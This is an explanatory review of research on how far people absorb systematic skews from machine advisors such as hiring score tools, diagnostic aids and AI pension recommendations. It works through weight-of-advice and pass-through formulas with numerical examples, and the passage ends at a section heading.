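# How much people absorb systematic skews from machine advisors

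## What a skewed advisor is and how its influence is measured

A machine advisor is software that gives a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use such software to suggest diagnoses, employers to rank applicants, and courts to assess defendants. The recommendation may be a number, a yes-or-no label or a passage of text. Research on how people respond draws on older psychology experiments on taking advice from other people and on older studies of automation in cockpits and control rooms.

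Suppose an employer uses a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and always gives applicants from one region four points less than their applications deserve. A recruiter reads each application, sees the score and enters a rating. None of the four-point skew reaches the rating if the recruiter ignores the score, and all of it does if the recruiter copies the score. Most people presumably fall somewhere in between, and only experiments can show where. *Michael is better than Mehmet* examines a similar case, in which a biased system supports hiring decisions.

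The size of that share matters because organisations and lawmakers often treat the human reviewer as the safeguard against a faulty system. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a literature review for Microsoft, observe that calls for more human oversight make users "the last line of defense against AI failures". In medicine, the system is usually said to advise while the professional decides. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether this happens in practice. It gives the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who takes a patient's history, ECG and blood tests, then consults an AI system for chest pain, as the department's guideline requires. Heavy workload and time pressure, both common in emergency departments, make uncritical acceptance more likely, as does confidence in the system. If the doctor passes on most of the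 system's skew, her review adds little protection, whatever oversight the law requires of her.

### Skew and noise

A skew is a systematic lean in an advisor's output, in the same direction across cases. Noise is error that varies in direction from case to case and so averages out. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, uses a standard way of writing this down, in which any numerical judgment is the sum of the truth, a constant error and a random one:

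estimate = truth + skew + noise

Averaging *n* estimates with independent noise shrinks the typical size of that noise by a factor of √*n*, so the mean of 100 estimates has a tenth of the noise of a single one. Averaging does not reduce a skew that all the estimates share. Advice from many people therefore usually helps, but it stops helping when they all lean the same way. One tool that advises every recruiter in a company exposes them all to the same skew.

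The usual accuracy figures can hide a skew. If one scoring tool errs by +9, −7, +6 and −8 points on four applications, and another errs by −4 on each, the second looks better because its average error is 4 points rather than 7.5. But the first tool's errors sum to zero, while the second scores everyone four points too low. If it does this only to applicants from one region, they lose ground to all the others. A recruiter who sees one file at a time may easily miss the skew, because a score of 71 in place of 75 looks reasonable, whereas a nine-point error may look odd beside the application itself. The pattern appears only when someone compares many cases.

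A skew can also be confined to one type of case. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested an advisor with such a skew. Psychology students looked at images of tissue samples, each made of 2,500 dark and light cells, and diagnosed a fictitious disease according to which colour predominated. A simulated AI labelled each sample positive or negative. It was right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on all ten that had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light. Students who had learnt that mostly dark cells meant disease therefore saw ten healthy samples labelled positive. The experimenters kept these ten out of the first ten trials so that the students would see the system perform well before it began to fail. The system's overall accuracy of 83 per cent does not reveal that it was wrong on every sample of one type.

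Vicente and Matute define algorithmic bias as systematic error, and they expected it to affect people more deeply than occasional random mistakes. They also describe how it arises. If doctors have long misdiagnosed a condition whenever a certain feature is present, a system that learns from their records will learn the misdiagnosis too.

In the tissue task, anyone can count the cells and show that the AI is wrong. Many skews can't be checked this way. If an assistant always prefers the cautious investment to the bold one, or steers every customer dispute towards compromise, a sensible person could defend each recommendation, and the skew is visible only across many of them. Without a right answer to compare against, researchers can randomly assign people to advisors skewed in different directions and measure how much their decisions differ. The pass-through is the share of the difference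 between the advisors' recommendations that appears in people's final decisions. Job applications fall between these cases. Nobody knows exactly what score an application deserves, but an auditor can submit the same application under two names and see whether the score changes.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the evidence on how far people move towards advice comes from one design, usually traced to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. Until then, decision research had mostly looked at individuals deciding alone or groups deciding together. Sniezek and Buckley wanted studies that "represent the social aspect of many important decision making situations" (quoted in Chang, 2014, *Is It Best to Have It All*). In their design, a "judge" makes the decision and is responsible for it, while an "advisor" can only inform it. The task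 may be to estimate a quantity or, as Chang notes, to choose among fixed options.

In Yaniv's first study, an example of the estimation version, thirty undergraduates used computers to answer fifteen questions about the dates of historical events from the last 300 years.

1. For each question the student typed a best estimate, along with a low and a high limit that should contain the true date with 95 per cent probability.
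2. After all fifteen, the same questions came round again. Each now appeared with the student's own earlier estimate and the estimate of an advisor, whom the screen identified only by a letter.
3. The student typed a final estimate, and was free to keep the first one, adopt the advice or settle anywhere else.

For each question, the computer gave the student one estimate drawn at random from a pool of 50 that other students had given earlier, so its errors were like those the student would encounter by asking other students. Nobody learnt the correct answers during the session. Students earned a bonus of one shekel for each final estimate with a smaller than average error, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

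In the sample question, on the year the Suez Canal opened, the judge has said 1905 and the advisor says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge is 36 years too late and the advisor 39 years too early. Their midpoint, 1867.5, is only 1.5 years out. Advice helps in this way when errors point in different directions. If the advisor had belonged to a group that always places events too late, moving towards the advice would not have offset the judge's error.

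Drawing advice at random from a pool keeps it realistic but gives the experimenter little control over it. In a later study, Yaniv had the computer generate the advice by applying a simple transformation to each student's first estimate, which fixed in advance how far the advice was from that estimate. Researchers can use the same method to build a skew of known size into an advisor.

It is unclear how well such experiments reflect decisions at work. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles from 2006 to 2020, 82 per cent of which included laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, an anonymous peer gives advice whether or not the participant wants it, the decision takes minutes, and only a small payment is at stake. In organisations, managers usually know their advisors, decisions can take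 months, and bad ones may damage reputations. A scoring tool is arguably like the anonymous peer in that it also gives a bare number the user may not have asked for, but the user encounters the tool repeatedly and has a job at stake.

The design also requires a first estimate before the advice arrives, which many real users never make. A recruiter may well open the file with the score already at the top. Vicente and Matute likewise showed the AI's label together with the tissue sample. They had no earlier answer to measure a change against, so they compared students who saw the labels with students who judged the same samples unaided.

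### The weight of advice

Where there is a first estimate, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance there was to move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first says 100, sees advice of 150 and ends at 120 has moved 20 of the 50 units toward the advice, so the weight is 0.4. The formula also works when the advice is below the first estimate. If the judge in the Suez question had revised 1905 to 1875, the weight would be −30 divided by −75, again 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person kept the first estimate, 0.5 means the estimate and the advice counted equally, and 1 means the person adopted the advice entirely.

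The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero. When the advice is very close to the first estimate, a small adjustment made for some other reason can produce a large weight. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight, and one who overshoots it gets a weight above 1. Yaniv treats the weight as well defined only when the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice. It did so in over 95 per cent of cases, so the problem is minor for ordinary estimates.

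Different responses to advice can produce the same average weight. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed data from several advice studies and found that the weights cluster in three groups, with some people ignoring the advice, some adopting it outright and the rest landing in between. Himmelstein's model therefore has two stages. A person first makes a quick choice to decline, adopt or compromise, and only those who compromise face the harder decision of how far to move. An average weight of 0.4 could come from a company where a hundred recruiters each move two-fifths of the way towards the tool's score, or from one where sixty ignore it and forty copy it. With the four-point skew, every applicant from the region loses 1.6 points in the first company, while in the second most lose nothing and the rest lose all four. The average loss is the same, but a remedy that suits one company might do nothing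 in the other.

The weight of advice measures only how much the advice influenced a person, not whether the person was right to move. It can be the same 0.4 whether the advice is good or skewed.

### Automation bias and over-reliance

Much advice from machines comes as an alarm, a label or an instruction. Engineers and psychologists who study such advice use the term "automation bias" for accepting an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* takes its formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

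People who rely too much on an automated aid make two kinds of mistake. A commission error occurs when a person acts on a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite other evidence against it. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty undergraduates carried out simulated flight tasks on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button as the aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt six times and a wrong instruction another six times. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and the map never did, so they could have avoided both kinds of error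 by checking those instruments each time.

Omission and commission errors are measured differently. People without an aid also miss events, so Skitka could compare omission errors on the same six events between students with and without the aid. But someone without an aid has no wrong instruction to follow, so Skitka could only count commission errors rather than compare them between groups.

With a screening tool, the omission error may be the harder one to see. Suppose the tool flags rejected applications that merit a second look, but flags too few from one region. The recruiter sees no low score to question, because the skew consists entirely of files that nobody opens. The weight of advice can't measure this skew either, since the tool gives no number for the recruiter to move towards. Complacency, a related idea, concerns how closely people watch a system. *Complacency and bias in human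 use of automation* (2010), a review that tries to explain complacency and automation bias with one model, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) contrasts it with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, and calls reliance appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from wrong advice and act on the difference. Good results alone do not prove that they can, because a person who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, while fully absorbing any skew in the remaining case. Over-reliance is a behavior, unlike trust, which is a feeling, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that it is typically unintentional.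 Because the term presupposes that the advice was wrong, it has no clear meaning when the advice leans toward one of several defensible options. Researchers can then measure how far people moved, but they cannot show that people moved too far, because there is no correct answer to compare against.

Algorithm aversion is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more weight for the same reason. An experiment has to isolate the effect of the source, most simply by showing everyone the same advice and telling some people that a person produced it and others that an algorithm did. Both terms describe a difference between two weights, so they don't show how large the weights are. Someone who gives advice a weight of 0.5 when it comes from a person and 0.4 when it comes from an algorithm shows algorithm aversion, but still moves two-fifths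 of the way towards the algorithm's recommendation.

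## How weight on advice turns into skew in decisions

Rearranging the formula for the weight of advice shows where an advisor's skew ends up. If w is the weight, then

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × advice

Both estimates on the right consist of the truth, a skew and some noise. Over many cases the noise averages out. If the weight stays the same from case to case, this leaves

final skew = (1 − w) × own skew + w × advisor's skew

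If a hiring tool scores applicants from one region four points too low, a recruiter with no skew of her own who gives it a weight of 0.4 will score them 1.6 points too low. If she already scores them four points too low, her weight makes no difference, because any mixture of the two estimates is also four points too low. This could easily happen with a tool that learnt from the past decisions of recruiters like her. A recruiter who scores these applicants two points too high would end up with no skew if she gave the tool a weight of one third.

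The formula also shows how a skew could grow with use. If working with the tool gradually pulled the recruiter's own estimates towards the tool's, her final skew would approach the full four points even if she never gave its advice a weight above 0.4.

### When accepting some skew is reasonable

A person who moves towards advice gives up some of her own noise and takes on some of the advisor's noise and skew. One way to judge whether the exchange is worthwhile is the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, which equals the squared skew plus the variance of the noise. (The variance is the square of the spread, or standard deviation.) Suppose the judge has no skew and her errors are independent of the advisor's. If V is the variance of her noise, U the variance of the advisor's noise and s the advisor's skew, then

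mean squared error = (1 − w)²V + w²(U + s²)

The slope of this curve is −2(1 − w)V + 2w(U + s²). Setting it to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

best weight = V / (V + U + s²)

An advisor's squared skew counts the same as its variance, so for someone choosing a single weight, an advisor with a skew of 10 and no noise is as useful as one with a spread of 10 and no skew.

Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021) prove this formula in *Optimal Model Averaging* for a problem in statistics, such as combining the results of a hospital's own small trial with those of a trial elsewhere. They also prove that the best weight reduces the error by a share equal to that weight, and that any positive weight below twice the best one is still better than using no advice. The same algebra applies to a person taking advice, although it gives the weight she should choose and doesn't predict her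 actual choice.

Suppose the judge's spread is 20, the advisor's spread is 10 and the advisor's skew is 10. The best weight is 400 / (400 + 100 + 100), or 0.67.

| Weight on advice | Skew in the final estimate | Variance of the noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 160 | 176 |
| 0.67 | 6.7 | 89 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 80 | 144 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 |

At the best weight, the judge's squared error falls by two thirds, from 400 to 133, but 6.7 points of skew remain in her decisions. If she cares only about squared error, she should accept that skew, because any smaller weight would make her less accurate. In this example, even copying the advice outright would halve her error.

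If she knows the size of the skew, she can do better by subtracting 10 from every piece of advice, which leaves unskewed advice with a spread of 10. The best weight then rises to 0.8, the error drops to 80 and no skew remains. But few users know the size of an advisor's skew.

A judge who wrongly believes that the advisor has no skew will also choose a weight of 0.8, without subtracting anything. Her error is then 144, only slightly above the minimum, but it rises as the skew grows. At that weight, the advice makes her less accurate than she would be alone once the skew exceeds about 22 points. With a skew of 30, her error is 656, compared with 400 alone.

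Giving advice less than the best weight reduces the skew people absorb more than it reduces the gain in accuracy. A weight of 0.4, well below the best weight, brings 84 per cent of the possible reduction in error but only 60 per cent of the skew that the best weight would bring. Egocentric discounting, the psychologists' term for giving one's own first estimate more weight than its accuracy warrants, therefore gives some protection against a skewed advisor.

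These figures assume that the judge's errors and the advisor's errors are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the smallest achievable mean squared error in the example rises from 133 to 175. Mean squared error also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. Accepting the 6.7 points of skew may benefit the recruiter but harm applicants from a region that the tool always marks down.

### Many users of one advisor

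Suppose 100 people use this advisor, each on a different case, and all give it the best weight of 0.67. The typical error in a single estimate falls from 20 points without advice to 11.5 with it. The average of the 100 estimates, however, becomes less accurate. Without advice, the individual errors largely cancel, and the average is typically off by 2 points. With advice, even less noise remains in the average, but everyone has absorbed the same 6.7 points of skew, so the average is off by about 6.7. In this example, the averages with and without advice are equally accurate for seven users, and for larger groups the average is more accurate without advice.

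The effect matters when decisions are averaged or added up, as in the share of applicants hired from each region or a company's total sales forecast. If 100 people all judge the same case and see the same recommendation, the advisor's noise on that case doesn't cancel out either. It averages out only over many cases.

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, reach a similar result for writing and other work in which people have different tastes and there is no correct answer. In their mathematical model, each user decides how much effort to spend telling an AI what she wants. People with common tastes accept the default output, people with less common tastes make the effort to explain what they want, and people with the rarest tastes work without the AI. A small directional bias in the AI barely reduces users' satisfaction overall, but it shifts what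 they produce even when they try to correct it, because a full correction would take more effort than it is worth to them. When everyone uses the AI, making it easier to tell the AI what one wants reduces the shift. The model assumes that users rationally weigh effort against fit, so the result does not depend on careless use.

### Measuring pass-through

All of this takes the weight as known. An experimenter can instead measure the transfer directly, by randomly giving people one of two recommendations and comparing their decisions. For numbers,

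pass-through = (average decision with advice 1 − average decision with advice 2) / (advice 1 − advice 2)

Suppose an employer randomly gives half its recruiters the tool that marks one region down by four points and the other half a corrected version. If the two groups' ratings of applicants from that region differ by 1.6 points on average, the pass-through is 1.6 divided by 4, or 0.4. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the recruiters' own skew and the true quality of the applications don't bias the comparison. When everyone gives the advice the same weight in every case, the pass-through equals that weight.

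A recommendation may also consist of several numbers. In the pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed every portfolio on a line from a cautious recommendation, at 0, to a bold one, at 1. The pass-through is the difference between the two groups' average positions on the line.

For a choice between options A and B, the definition is

pass-through = share choosing A when the advisor leans to A − share choosing A when it leans to B

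Researchers often report how frequently people agreed with the advisor, and this figure converts easily if a fair coin decided each lean. Let p be the share choosing A under a lean to A, and q the share choosing A under a lean to B. Half the decisions agree with the advisor at rate p and half at rate 1 − q, so the agreement rate a is (p + 1 − q) / 2. Rearranging gives

pass-through = p − q = 2a − 1

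People who ignore the advisor agree with it half the time by chance, so 50 per cent agreement means a pass-through of zero. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found that expert analysts in a trial agreed with the advisor 86 per cent of the time, a pass-through of 72 percentage points. If no one deliberately went against the advisor, its lean determined 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analysts would have chosen the same option whatever the lean, and half of those choices matched it by chance.

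The conversion fails when the advisor's leans are split unevenly between the options. Suppose an advisor leans to A in 80 per cent of cases, and people who ignore it also choose A 80 per cent of the time. They agree with it in 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The formula would convert that to 36 points of pass-through, but the true figure is zero. High agreement with an ordinary commercial assistant is therefore weak evidence of its influence, because the assistant may recommend what most people would choose anyway.

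### Comparing with people who had no advice

Pass-through measures the effect of changing an advisor's lean, but many experiments measure the effect of introducing the advisor, by comparing advised people with an unadvised group. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A on their own, 90 per cent choose it when an advisor leans to A, and 18 per cent choose it when the advisor leans to B. Pass-through is 90 minus 18, or 72 points. Compared with the unadvised group, the lean to A appears to add 30 points and the lean to B appears to remove 42. If 95 per cent had chosen A on their own, a lean to A could have added at most five points, even if everyone followed it.

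When the advice is a number, the comparison also depends on people's own skew. Recruiters who already mark a region down by four points will give the same average rating with the skewed tool as without it. An auditor comparing the two groups might conclude that the tool had no influence, but a corrected tool at a weight of 0.4 would have raised those ratings by 1.6 points. An unadvised group is still needed to find out whether people would be better off without the tool, because comparing two skewed advisors cannot show this.

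### Yes-or-no decisions

A doctor who must call a scan positive or negative cannot move two-fifths of the way towards the tool's advice. Psychologists describe such decisions with signal detection theory, which assumes that a person forms an impression of how strong the evidence is and answers "yes" if it passes a decision threshold. On this account, a "yes" from the tool lowers the threshold and a "no" raises it.

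Suppose the doctor's impressions average 0 for healthy scans and 2 for diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1, she calls 84 per cent of diseased scans and 16 per cent of healthy ones positive. Now suppose a "yes" from the tool lowers her threshold to 0.5 and a "no" raises it to 1.5. She then calls a healthy scan positive 31 per cent of the time after a "yes" and 7 per cent of the time after a "no", a pass-through of 24 percentage points.

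The same shift has more effect on borderline cases. For scans whose evidence averages 1, exactly midway, the two rates are 69 and 31 per cent, so the pass-through is 38 points. For scans that look plainly healthy, averaging −1, the pass-through is 6 points. Pass-through will therefore be higher in experiments with hard cases than in experiments with easy ones, even if the participants respond to advice in the same way.

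Moving the threshold can be sensible, just as giving weight to a numerical estimate can. If half the scans are diseased, both kinds of mistake are equally costly and the tool's errors are independent of the doctor's, the best shift is ln(r)/d, where r is how many times as often the tool gives its answer for one kind of scan as for the other, and d is the distance between the two averages. A tool that is right on 80 per cent of both kinds gives each answer four times as often when that answer is correct as when it is wrong, so with averages 2 apart the best shift is 0.69 in either direction.

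A tool that leans towards "yes" might flag 90 per cent of diseased scans but also 50 per cent of healthy ones. Its "yes" is weak evidence and justifies a shift of only 0.29, while its "no" is strong evidence and justifies 0.80. A doctor who knew about the skew would give less weight to a "yes" than to a "no". A doctor who shifts equally for both answers carries part of the skew into her diagnoses.

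The model assumes that she still looks at the scan. Someone with automation bias may enter the tool's answer without looking, so the strength of the evidence makes no difference. Obvious cases can help distinguish a shifted threshold from copying, because a moderate shift changes few decisions on them, while copying changes as many as it does on hard cases.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply signal detection to a related decision, whether to accept advice at all. The person has to tell right advice from wrong, and the threshold is her general reluctance to accept advice. Across ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, when people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent where it was wrong. On the scale of the scan example, where healthy and diseased scans were 2 apart, those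 rates place right and wrong advice only about 0.4 apart. People who relied on reluctance alone would therefore reject good advice along with skewed advice.

### What an average weight can hide

Himmelstein found that some people ignore advice and others copy it, and this mixture also affects how much they gain from it. In the worked example, if everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.4, the mean squared error falls from 400 to 176. If 60 per cent ignore it and 40 per cent copy it, the first group stays at 400 and the second reaches 200, for an average of 320. The average skew is four points in both cases, but the mixed group gets little more than a third of the reduction in error.

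One person may also switch between ignoring advice and adopting it from case to case. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) includes a simple model of someone who uses advice only when its stated confidence exceeds her own by 0.1 on a probability scale. Under such a rule, the tool's skew enters her decisions where she is least sure of herself, and more of it enters when the tool overstates its confidence. Her average weight on advice would reveal neither pattern, so researchers have to look at the weights person by person and case by case.

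Pass-through is also an average, so it can hide the same mixture. It can differ from the mean weight in the same data because people may weight near and distant advice differently. Suppose half the participants first say 40 and the other half say 70, and a coin flip decides whether each sees advice of 50 or 60. The advice is always 10 or 20 points from the participant's first answer.

| Weight when advice is 10 away | Weight when advice is 20 away | Mean weight | Average final estimate after advice of 50 | Average final estimate after advice of 60 | Pass-through |
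|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 53 | 57 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 51.5 | 58.5 | 0.7 |

When people discount distant advice, as in the middle row, someone who starts at 40 moves up 5 points after seeing 50 and 6 after seeing 60. She responds to advice, but raising the advice by ten points raises her answer by only one. An employer deciding whether to correct a skewed tool needs that one-point figure, which the mean weight would overstate fourfold.

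The estimated weight also depends on how researchers average across cases. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) fits one weight to all its data, which in effect counts each case in proportion to the squared distance between the first estimate and the advice. As a check, it also averages the individual weights after dropping cases with a distance below five units and cutting off values below 0 or above 1. In the middle row of the table, the fitted weight would be 0.34 and the simple average 0.4.

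The two measures can also differ because people have second thoughts. People asked the same question twice may change their answer without any advice, and if they happen to move towards the recommendation, the weight of advice counts the change as an effect of the advice. In a randomised comparison, both groups have second thoughts, so these cancel. The two measures can still be close. In the pension experiment, Choi and colleagues found a mean weight of 0.41 and a pass-through of 0.37.

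Pass-through describes how people respond to the two recommendations the experimenter chose, so a wider or narrower gap between them might give a different figure. But it doesn't require an estimate made before seeing the advice, so an employer can measure it among recruiters who see the score as soon as they open each file.

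## How much people move towards numerical advice

People who receive a numerical recommendation usually move between a quarter and two-fifths of the way towards it. In the experiment with historical dates, Yaniv found a mean weight of advice of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less weight than their own estimates. Three earlier studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had found the same tendency. Participants in those studies responded to the quality of the advice but discounted good advice as well as poor. Across 129 pooled samples with 17,296 participants, the average weight is higher, at 0.39.

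Weights vary widely around this average. Among Yaniv's students, the middle half had mean weights between 0.19 and 0.47. The pooled results also differ far more than chance would produce, and the true averages in different experimental conditions have a standard deviation of about 0.16. If those averages follow a bell curve, 95 per cent lie between roughly 0.07 and 0.71, so a hiring tool that marks one region down by four points could lower the final scores of that region's applicants by 0.3 to 2.8 points.

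What people hear about the advisor predicts the weight, but age, gender and the individualism of a culture do not. The weight averages 0.48 when experimenters present the advisor as an expert or a good source, 0.37 when their description is neutral, and 0.32 when they present the advisor as a poor source. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues also found, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, that people discounted identical advice less when they believed it came from an algorithm. For a tool whose vendor advertises its accuracy, 0.48 is probably a better guess than 0.39.

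The true average may be a little lower than these figures. Studies that find high weights seem more likely to be published, and researchers typically record a move away from the advice as a weight of zero.

### Why people favour their own estimates

If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate and unskewed, and their errors are independent, the best weight to put on the advice is 0.5. Most people give it less. *Seeking advice* describes this underweighting, called egocentric discounting, as the most consistent finding on how people use advice. Psychologists disagree about its cause.

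Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the advisor's. A student who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember something about the period that supports 1905, but is given no support for the advisor's 1830. On this account, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, because they can think of more evidence for their own view, and Yaniv's more knowledgeable students did. A scoring tool that shows only a number would also be easy to discount, because its users don't see the reasons behind the number.

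A second explanation is overconfidence. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that fact-checkers responded too little to an AI's predictions mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgment, and less because they distrusted the AI. This fits Yaniv's account fairly well, since someone who can recall only the evidence for her own answer is likely to overrate it.

But access to their own reasons may not fully explain why people discount advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had some participants make the judgment from another person's perspective. These participants weighted the available opinions more equally and were more accurate than those who judged from their own perspective. They presumably still remembered their own reasons, so some of the discounting seems to come from people's attachment to an answer because it is theirs.

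*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues instead that discounting advice is a sensible habit that looks like a mistake only in the laboratory. Participants would earn more if they took more advice, but outside the laboratory trusting too much can do great harm. The formula for the best weight gives this argument some support. If the advisor's noise has the same spread as the judge's, a weight of 0.39 is best when the advisor's skew is about three-quarters of that spread, and a weight of 0.27 is best when the skew is 1.3 times the spread. A person who cannot rule out skews of that size is not obviously wrong to discount advice.

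People should be more cautious with some advisors than with others, but their caution depends only weakly on who is advising. The difference between a neutral advisor and one with a poor description is just 0.05. People also give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them (Yaniv, 2012). Eight independent opinions deserve much more weight than two, unless all eight share a skew.

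### Distance, confidence and difficulty

Yaniv also found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their first estimate. In his example, someone thinks two places are about 10 miles apart. If an advisor says 15, she may conclude that the distance is a bit longer than she thought. If the advisor says 80, she will suspect that one of them has made a mistake. Yaniv draws on older research on persuasion, including an experiment in which Bochner and Insko (1966) recommended anything from eight hours of sleep a night down to none. People moved a smaller share of the way towards the more extreme recommendations.

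People should therefore accept small skews more readily than large ones. If a tool takes four points off every application from a region, its scores look like a slightly strict colleague's, but if it takes off forty, people are likely to doubt them.

The weight people give advice also depends on the kind of question. When they know nothing about the advisor's quality, they give advice an average weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on matters of opinion or uncertain quantities, such as forecasts and ratings. They therefore rely more on advice where a skew is hardest to notice, because nobody can check the answer. If rating a job application falls in the second group, the four-point skew lowers the applicant's rating by 2.2 points instead of 1.4.

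Low confidence raises the weight of numerical advice, but the pattern differs when the advisor gives only a label. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the hidden workings of an AI), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 160 photographs of faces to each of 377 people in the United States. For each face, participants used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise the probability. Either the initial or the final probability could determine a $6 bonus, so participants had reason to take both seriously.

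On average, participants moved only 7 percentage points towards the recommendation, and they hardly moved when it confirmed a belief they held strongly. They moved most when it contradicted a belief they were almost sure of. Those who first gave a probability of 10 per cent or less and then saw "over 21" went from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent on average, while those who began between 40 and 50 per cent rose by only about 8 points.

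This pattern is closer to a constant weight on the advice, though it looks like the reverse of Yaniv's distance effect. On average, people stopped revising upwards once their first belief was above 62 per cent, and stopped revising downwards once it was below 31 per cent. If we treat the labels "over 21" and "under 21" as advice of 62 and 31 per cent, people moved about half of the way to the first and about three-tenths of the way to the second, whether they started near certainty or near the middle. In one of the models that Kovach and colleagues fitted, people behave similarly, moving part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with the recommendation.

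Participants who were nearly certain may have been wise to move a long way, because they were often certain without good reason. Participants' first beliefs were on the correct side of 50 per cent for 61.8 per cent of the faces, while the AI's recommendations were on the correct side for 76.3 per cent. Their final beliefs were on the correct side for 66.2 per cent, so even with these moves they closed less than a third of the gap.

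### The pension experiment

Most of this evidence comes from trivia and guessing tasks. Choi and colleagues instead studied a decision their participants face in real life, how to invest a pension. They recruited 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 with defined-contribution pensions, in which the employee chooses the investments and bears the risk. Each participant saw a table with the past returns, risk grade and volatility of eleven products and divided a pension balance among them. Participants then saw the table again, with an AI's recommended portfolio beside their own, and entered a final division.

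Choi and colleagues randomly showed each participant one of two portfolios, each recommended by a different OpenAI model given the same product information. They asked each model 100 times and used its most frequent answer. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio was riskier, with 30 per cent in one of the two riskiest products, while GPT-4o's had 40 per cent in the two safest. Participants knew only that an AI system had made the recommendation. The researchers separately randomised whether the portfolio came with a short paragraph explaining it.

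The balance was hypothetical, but each person earned a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won (at most about 20 US dollars). The amount depended on how their chosen portfolio grew until age 60 in a computer simulation.

The pass-through was 0.37, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.43. It was similar for most features of the portfolios:

| Feature | Difference between the two recommendations (bold minus cautious) | Difference between the two groups' final portfolios | Pass-through |
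|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 39% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Share in low-risk products | −20 points | −7.7 points | 39% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |

With a balance of 100 million won, a person who drew the bold recommendation would on average hold almost 14 million more in high-risk products than one who drew the cautious recommendation. The choice of model thus changed how much risk people took, but Choi and colleagues detected no difference between the groups in return per unit of risk, a measure of how well they invested.

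The average again combines different responses. Of the 400 participants, 77 left their portfolios unchanged. The other 323, or 81 per cent, made some revision, and 95 per cent of these moved towards the recommendation they had seen. On average, the revisers covered 51 per cent of the distance. Counting the others as zero gives

mean weight = 0.81 × 0.51 + 0.19 × 0 = 0.41

If everyone had revised and still moved about half way towards the recommendation, the weight would have been 0.51. If the same 81 per cent had copied the recommendation, it would have been 0.81. An employer could therefore try to limit a skewed tool's influence by reducing either the number of people who revise or how far they move.

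The pass-through differs slightly from this mean weight because it measures only movement along the line between the two recommendations, not movement from each person's own starting point. Revisers also made many changes of their own, which account for nearly half of the average revision, measured by squared length.

The written rationale made no detectable difference. Pass-through was 0.32 without it and 0.41 with it, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.18). Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons behind it, which implies that a rationale should increase the weight they give it. The result leans that way, but the estimates are compatible with anything from a small reduction to an increase of about 0.22, which is too imprecise to show whether a rationale has an effect.

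Some participants also seemed overconfident. After the task, 27 per cent of participants said that their first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3 per cent. Those with this false belief moved about 14 per cent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else. Participants answered the question after deciding, so some may have ignored the advice for other reasons and then justified their choice.

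The result might be different with real pensions. People might be more careful with more money at stake, but many employees rarely change their pension investments, and a recommendation can't affect someone who never sees it.

### A weight that hardly adapts

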